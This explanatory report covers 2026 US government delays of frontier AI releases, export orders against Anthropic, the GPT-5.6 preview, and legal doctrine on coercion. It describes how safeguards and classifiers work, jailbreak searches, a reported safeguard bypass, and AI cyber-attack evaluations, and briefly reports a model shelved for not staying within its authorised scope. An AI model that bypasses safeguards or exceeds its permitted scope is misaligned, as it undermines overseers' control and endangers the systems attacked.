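# Government-requested delays to frontier AI releases, and public stakes in AI companies as leverage

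## How governments came to hold up AI releases

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and until 2026 the American ones mostly decided for themselves when to release them to the public. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice within two weeks. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest systems, and the White House asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to limit its next model to a few customers. By early July, according to news reports, OpenAI was offering the government a 5% share of the company. Since then, people have argued about both who may delay a release and who should own the companies.

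### How a model reaches its users

The developer's own staff use a new model first. This stage, internal deployment, covers any use inside the company, including work on the next model. A limited release often follows, in which the company opens the model to a named or approved group. In late June, for example, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to selected partners, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model reaches general release when any paying customer, or anyone at all, can use it.

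The effect of a government's intervention depends on which stage of deployment it targets. A hold on general release still lets the developer use the model internally. The order to Anthropic went further because it also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Some proposals would restrict internal use directly. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days.

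Anthropic and OpenAI offer their leading models as a service. Users send requests over the internet and never hold the model itself, so the company can restrict or end their access at once. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 in the afternoon on June 12 and announced the same day that it had disabled both models for every customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and run them on their own machines. Neither the company nor a government can recall the copies once they have spread, so any delay has to come before the weights are released.

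Safeguards are the measures developers take to stop people from using a model for harm. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes OpenAI's. The company trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, and separate programs called classifiers check the output for dangerous cyber or biological content as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a classifier warning can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the answer fails the review, the user never sees it. OpenAI may also look at activity across an account, since a single conversation is often not enough to distinguish a criminal from a security professional doing much the same technical work. It does not give everyone access to the most sensitive functions by default. OpenAI warned users that the safeguards would sometimes block or slow legitimate work.

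Jailbreaking a model means bypassing its safeguards to get help that its developer meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests and settings. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours of computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it still has a standing process for fixing new ones. If a government accepts a release because of the model's safeguards and those safeguards fail, it has accepted the release of the capabilities they were meant to block. Anthropic's understanding was that the government acted on June 12 because it believed it had learned of a jailbreak.

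### Why hacking became the trigger

Concern about hacking led the US government to act in 2026. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 describes models that can find previously unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a note to clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, also traces the order to reports of such abilities.

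Much of the public evidence came from Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. AISI had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems like for like, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

The simpler tests used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests only one skill, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a range, a mock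 corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results.

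The range was an easy target, though, because it had no active defenders, it lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI limited its claim to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has network access, and it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. No earlier model had finished the first range, but the success rate of 3 in 10 is a rough estimate because the sample is small. Its exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%.

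The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in a later round, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be partly luck. GPT-5.5's result is harder to dismiss because it means a second company had the ability, so holding back only Anthropic's model would not have contained it. AISI also noted that its estimate had changed with a new version of the same model. A check at release can miss such improvements.

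These comparisons contributed to the decision on GPT-5.6. Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a source who said that both OpenAI and the administration regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI was more guarded in its own account. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the series, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-writing while using about a third of the output. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

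Holding up releases was a change in policy for the Trump administration. According to Semafor, the administration had started by removing Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models.

### Who acts for the US government

"The White House" here means the president and the offices around him. These include the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose concerns reportedly prompted the request to OpenAI (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026). The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can require a company to get a licence before exporting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce, tests AI models for the government. The Treasury (the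 finance ministry) and the defence and homeland security departments share the job of designing the voluntary review scheme that Trump called for in June.

No single agency is plainly in charge. The request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic from Commerce, and Gold found AI companies confused about which agency was directing policy. Under the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, decides which models the review scheme covers. The executive order does not name CAISI.

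### The events of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an executive order that calls for a voluntary scheme of government review before release. |
| June 12 | Anthropic receives an export-control letter and disables its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. |
| June 25 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6; the limited release starts the next day. |
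| June 30 | The government revokes its order to Anthropic. |
| July 2 | News reports describe an OpenAI offer to give the government a 5% stake. |
| July 9 | OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release. |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord on how the companies will police their own technology. |
| October 4 | Trump announces a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force". |
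| November 30 | Amodei and, hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publish calls for limits on AI development. |

The order to Anthropic stood for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. Both episodes concerned particular models, but from September the efforts became more general and vaguer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which has 120 days to report. Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

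The November statements addressed the development of models as well as their release. Amodei wants the government to have the power to pause a model's development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the November midterms had made safety legislation more likely.

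An equity stake, the subject of the July reports, is ownership of part of a company's shares. An owner of 5% of the shares can generally expect 5% of what the company pays out to shareholders, and gains or loses as the share price moves. Some shares carry no votes and give their owner no power to bind the company. Even with votes, a 5% owner cannot set a release date if the other owners disagree. Regulation is a separate power, which a government can use on a company in which it owns no shares. A government might receive shares as a gift, bargain for them or buy them. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since mid-November.

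### Requested, ordered and self-chosen delays

One way to classify a delay is by what would have happened had the company refused. In a delay request, a government asks a developer to postpone or limit a release but issues no binding order, so OpenAI could lawfully have said no in June. An ordered delay, such as Anthropic's, rests on legal authority, and a company that ignores it risks penalties. In a self-chosen delay, the company makes the decision itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By early December, the AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #197*, was calling the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model.

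The word "voluntary" causes much of the confusion because it has been used for different kinds of delay. OpenAI described its June preview as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, although the government had asked for it and was approving access customer by customer. In November, Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, used the same word for pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen themselves. Of these, only the June preview was a delay that a government brought about.

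The cases also don't fit the definitions neatly. OpenAI received its request thirteen days after Anthropic had received an order, so it almost certainly knew what the government could do to a developer. Anthropic went further than its order required. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive barred foreign nationals but did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure that it complied. The shutdown still counts as an ordered delay, since Anthropic would not have done so without the directive.

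Anthropic's pause in the autumn had a different cause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so its safety and security measures could keep up. It also put off pretraining (the long first phase of training) for a new model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

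## Asking a developer to wait: voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 request

The executive order Trump signed on June 2 created an official process for the government to examine a model before its release, with the developer's consent. Officials had 60 days to work out the details. The White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 about three weeks into that period, when there were still no settled rules on how long a delay could last or what would end it.

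### What the June order asks of developers

As worded, the White House order's scheme covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, must develop classified tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but had ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the scheme.

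A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its intellectual property and limit what officials may do with the model. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

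The order's 30-day period runs until the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". General release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. If a developer hands over a model on March 1 and the government uses the full 30 days, partners could have the model on March 31, and the public might get it in April or in August. Either date would be consistent with the order. Summaries often get this period wrong. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, for instance, describes testing up to 30 days before public release.

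The industry fought mainly over the length of the review. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies wanted closer to 14. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying that the order "gets in the way" and could have been a "blocker" in the race with China. Twelve days later he signed a version that allowed 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the other notable change was the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

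David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump on AI, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. He also said that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and to leave out "incremental version numbers", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Developers would avoid a delay only if the review can run alongside work they would be doing anyway, which is plausible, since OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and repairing GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch. But if a developer keeps changing the safeguards during the review, officials will have examined a different version from the one the public receives. The law firm Skadden was less sure than Sacks that developers would lose no time, and its *New AI Executive Order Calls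 for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that they consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

The order does not require developers to take part. Trump also added a clause that stops officials from using the section on frontier models to require a licence, preclearance or permit for a release. The clause limits only what they can do under that section. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, so the Commerce Department did not contradict the order's wording when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so if officials kept a model for 50 days, the developer could complain or stop cooperating but could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

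### Who sees the test results

Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require anyone to publish results, or even to name participating developers.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had worked more openly, publishing reports on what models could do. Soon after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order, according to unnamed insiders in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as a bid by Cairncross for more control over testing, and thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources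 and responsibilities.

The administration announced that the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which drew on reporting by Axios. An official said the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified. The White House planned to present the framework to companies on Tuesday, August 4. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished.

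There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret. A developer could train a model to score just under a known threshold, and a good test of hacking might contain techniques useful to criminals. That argument doesn't apply to the review procedure, because publishing how long a review lasts, who decides and how a developer can answer an adverse finding would not help an attacker. Without published rules, a customer or a rival cannot tell whether officials reviewed a model, or whether they treated two companies alike.

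CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Its annual allocation was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

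### The GPT-5.6 request, step by step

In its June 26 announcement, OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It said it was starting, "at their request", with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The partners would use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. General release was to follow "in the coming weeks".

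Most of the other details come from unnamed sources and a leaked memo. Politico reported on June 25 that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. If that is right, the request changed the company's plans. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, wrote that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

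Altman told his staff about the request in a memo on June 24 or 25 (news outlets disagree on the day). He wrote that the government would be approving access "customer by customer" during the preview, which would give officials a veto over each customer. OpenAI's public wording was milder, since a company that only shares a list of customers can still serve one whom officials dislike. The memo is the better evidence of how the arrangement worked, because Altman was explaining to his own employees what they would have to do. However, The Information published the memo's contents and OpenAI did not. OpenAI also declined to comment when CNN asked about the request.

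OpenAI complied but objected. Altman wrote in the memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", Gold reported. In its announcement, the company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI said it complied because a short preview was the best way to reach wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

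CAISI then did more testing, and company staff met officials. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, reflected how people understood the arrangement, although OpenAI had never legally needed permission. News of the company's offer of a 5% stake had broken on July 2, during the wait. The timing invites suspicion but doesn't establish that the offer affected the decision.

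Engadget also remarked that the wait was shorter than the 30 days in Trump's order. But the order gives the government up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives the model, while OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 throughout the 13-day wait. The order also has the NSA's director decide which models to cover, whereas CAISI reportedly tested GPT-5.6. The model was delayed despite Sacks's assurance about incremental version numbers, although OpenAI described it as a "broader step change in capabilities", which is close to the test Sacks had proposed.

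CAISI's assessments are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what the administration learned between June 26 and July 7. CAISI's tests might have shown that the safeguards held. Officials might have wanted time for partners to repair their own systems, or might have come to accept OpenAI's view of the risk. Each explanation would justify a different length of wait.

### Keeping new models from British testers

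In September the White House made a different kind of request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24 and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported.

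Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. The company declined to comment to Politico, so its reasons are uncertain. The export-control order in June would have given it reason to be careful about foreign access even without a request.

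A senior administration official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Either American officials had tested the model first, or the policy is newer than the official suggested.

The case for the policy is that if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government whose systems are exposed has a reason to test it first, and every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model could leak it. But AISI is a close ally's testing body with several times CAISI's budget, and it published its results on Mythos Preview. If the American review uses up the weeks before launch, AISI can't test the model in time for its findings to affect the release. Because CAISI had already stopped publishing,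 the request put at risk one of the few remaining sources of independent public evidence about new models, while officials were asking the public to trust their judgement of those models.

News coverage of other companies shows more discussion than requests for delay. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a consortium of companies called Project Glasswing, but Gold and Holmes presented that as Anthropic's own decision, so it does not count as a government-requested delay. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company appeared in a May announcement about working with CAISI, which the White House then had CAISI take down. Meta was in neither that announcement nor the group of three developers that commented on the draft framework. Its absence is weak evidence of reluctance, since it may not have been asked. Meta did sign the September accord, under which the companies have agreed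 to dates for auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of those dates concerns holding back a release.

### What a developer can do when asked

A developer that receives a request can comply, bargain over the terms or refuse. OpenAI complied because it expected cooperation to get GPT-5.6 to the public sooner. This makes sense if the company thinks refusal would bring a binding order like the one Anthropic received. Officials may also know about threats that the company doesn't. And if someone later misuses the model, a developer that let the government test it first is in a better position than one that refused.

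It is hard for a developer to comply just once. OpenAI called its preview a "short-term step" in June. By September an official was describing review before foreign testing as settled policy for every frontier model, although no law had passed in the meantime. A government that gets what it wants by asking has little reason to write rules that would also bind it, and each company that agrees makes it more awkward for the next one to refuse.

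Companies can bargain for better terms, as they did with some success in May, when the proposed review shrank from 90 days to 30. A developer could offer to release a particular model but limit its most sensitive cyber functions to vetted users, or ask for a fixed end date that only a specific finding could extend. Limiting functions depends on safeguards that survive jailbreaking, and it works much better for a hosted service than for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the restrictions. A fixed end date seems to me the more valuable concession, but a developer has to win it before the wait begins, while officials still need its agreement.

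Private bargaining also favours companies that already have people in Washington. A small developer may not know what terms OpenAI obtained, and so cannot ask for them. Before the GPT-5.6 request, Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He was talking about the order to Anthropic, but most of his complaint applies at least as well to the later request, which officials never published.

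Sometimes a developer would be right to refuse. In June, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's own tests, and that it believed the model was better at helping defenders than at carrying out whole attacks. Refusing would have forced the administration either to drop the matter or to use a formal power, which would have required a legal basis. OpenAI's own caveat that benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used" weakens this argument. A company that refuses because of its own test results needs those results to be right, and it cannot know what officials have seen. It must also consider that the government is a customer and a regulator of its next model.

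### When asking becomes coercion

American officials may try to persuade a company to do almost anything, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a private party suppress speech that they could not lawfully suppress directly. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission, created to protect young people from unsuitable books, had sent a distributor official notices listing books it found objectionable. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers later visited to ask what he had done in response. He stopped selling the listed books.

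The Court found that the notices worked in practice as a system of informal censorship without a judge, even though the commission had no power to punish anybody and Rhode Island argued that it had merely given advice. The distributor's compliance was no defence for the state, because people do not lightly ignore veiled threats of prosecution. The justices left room for officials to consult privately with a business about how to obey the law, so an unrecorded conversation is not unlawful in itself.

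The Supreme Court applied the principle again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The gun-rights group alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's, raised legal violations unrelated to the group's views, and indicated that she would be lenient about those violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The case had not gone to trial, so the Court did not decide whether they were true.

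The test in *Vullo* is whether a reasonable person, considering the whole context, would understand the official to be threatening adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. The Court treated four factors used by lower courts as useful guides rather than a checklist: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. A threat need not be explicit. The Court also noted that an inducement can be coercive, as when a regulator offers to overlook one matter in return for compliance on another.

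The test gives a mixed result for GPT-5.6. The request came from White House offices that cannot license a product, but the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a developer, and OpenAI answers to the same administration. As for how OpenAI perceived the request, Altman's memo shows reluctance, which is not the same as fear, and CNN's source described compliance as a path to a public launch. The text of the request is not public, and none of the accounts describes an official mentioning an export order or any other penalty, so a coercion claim would probably fail. A single message linking the request to Anthropic's treatment could change that result, which is one reason for developers to ask for such requests in writing.

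OpenAI could bring the claim, since the officials dealt with it directly, but a company that hopes for a quick decision on its next model has good reasons not to sue. Its customers could sue instead, but they would need standing, the personal stake that a person must have in order to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections, and the Supreme Court ruled that none of them had standing. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had often used their own judgement. To win an order against the officials, a plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a particular platform would soon restrict that plaintiff's speech because of what a particular official did.

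A customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have made the first half of that argument more easily, because OpenAI stated publicly that it was limiting access at the government's request. The second half would have been the problem, because the wait lasted only 13 days. By the time a court was ready to hear the case, the customer would have had the model and would have needed to show that the same thing was likely to happen again. Suing for damages is not a promising alternative. Vullo was a state official, and a federal statute allows damages claims against state officials who violate constitutional rights. No such statute covers federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Court refused to create a damages claim against them for retaliation over speech.

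All of this makes informal pressure hard to test in court even when it works. In an October letter to California's governor, Anthropic proposed a more formal process in which the government could ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. A judge would then hear the evidence before the developer had to make any concessions.

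### Whether releasing a model is speech

The coercion cases help a developer only if releasing a model counts as speech, and American courts have not settled that. The nearest precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs because programmers use code to communicate ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court held that the government could regulate what the program did when a computer ran it, even though the code also conveyed information to people who could read it.

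Publishing a model's weights is a little like publishing code, because researchers can learn from the weights and a developer can share years of work by releasing them. But nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and most people who download weights want to run the model. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that publishing weights is partly expressive and still allow a restriction aimed at the model's ability to break into computers, as long as the restriction did not burden much more speech than the government's purpose required.

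GPT-5.6 is further from *Junger*, because OpenAI keeps the weights and sells access to a service. OpenAI's best argument would start from the text the model produces. Users have a recognised interest in receiving information, and OpenAI chooses what the model will and won't output, much as an editor does. The opposing argument is that a speaker has to mean something, and OpenAI does not know what the model will produce for any given user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That ruling does not bind other courts.

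A court would also consider the purpose of the June request. The officials in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* disliked what the books and the gun group were saying. The White House was worried about hacking, and courts give the government more room when it regulates a dangerous function than when it targets an opinion. But if the government argued that releasing a model has nothing to do with speech, developers could cite the White House's own social media post about the executive order. According to King & Spalding, the post denied that the White House was conducting oversight of AI models and said that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

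## Ordering a developer to withhold a model: the export-control letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department based its June order to Anthropic on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. The order is the only one known to have made an American developer withdraw a frontier model. Commerce lifted it before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

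### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the company's strictest safeguards to date. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

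Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's much larger than that of any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may reach only the harmless material in the buffer, so a bypass alone is not enough to judge the danger. A universal jailbreak would also open up the dangerous abilities. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

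Officials then learned of a report that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around the safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), presents both accounts. Giving the administration's version, David Sacks claimed that the bypass would help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the export order was a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

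Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. At first the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report, Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals supported the company in an open letter dated June 14.

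The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. It named the models it had tested, so other people with the report could repeat the comparison, while the government has published no evidence. But Anthropic was testing in its own defence, and its results don't address Sacks's other charge, that it refused when officials asked it to act. Neither of its two posts mentions such a request. If Sacks is right, the episode began when Anthropic turned down a delay request, and it shows that refusing one can lead to an order to withhold the model.

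### The June 12 letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the order to Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy that Bloomberg saw, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

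Wilfully violating an order issued under the Export Control Reform Act is a crime, as a Justice Department filing in an unrelated case explains, and the Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. A company can also owe a civil penalty for an unintentional violation. The maximum for each violation is $300,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use its model, so the number of potential violations was very large.

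The regulations define a "foreign person" roughly as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A French engineer with a green card could still use Fable 5, but a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not.

The Straits Times reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters also saw the letter, and its account, carried in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The two reports are compatible. The regulation requires a finding of "unacceptable risk", and Lutnick seems to have stated that finding without the facts behind it.

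Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, had an interest in the matter because it represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so its shutdown also affected Americans. Export law gives Commerce no power to stop an American from using an American product at home. A developer that verified its users' identities could have kept its American customers, and the government would have needed another law to block their access.

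On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had tested all of them against one standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to act before the order went out. They also asked what would end the order, which Lutnick had not specified in his letter. They requested answers by June 26.

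### A partial exemption for Mythos 5

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to go public, and investors had recently valued it at more than $900 billion. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives more of the letter's text. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The licence requirement still applied to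 all other foreign users of Mythos 5 and remained unchanged for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved group to Fortune (2026) as a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

The government had thus cleared the product with fewer safeguards and held back the one with more. This makes sense if it was concerned about who would use the model, because a short list of known organisations is easier to watch than the public. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 also began on June 26, so by the end of that day the government was approving users one by one at both companies. OpenAI had accepted much the same arrangement as Anthropic, but without the penalties Anthropic faced if it served anyone else.

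### What ended the order

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that he confirmed the change on X. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane's summary, the letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to find and fix security risks, to help the government develop standards and protocols for its present and later models, and to report malicious activity to officials.

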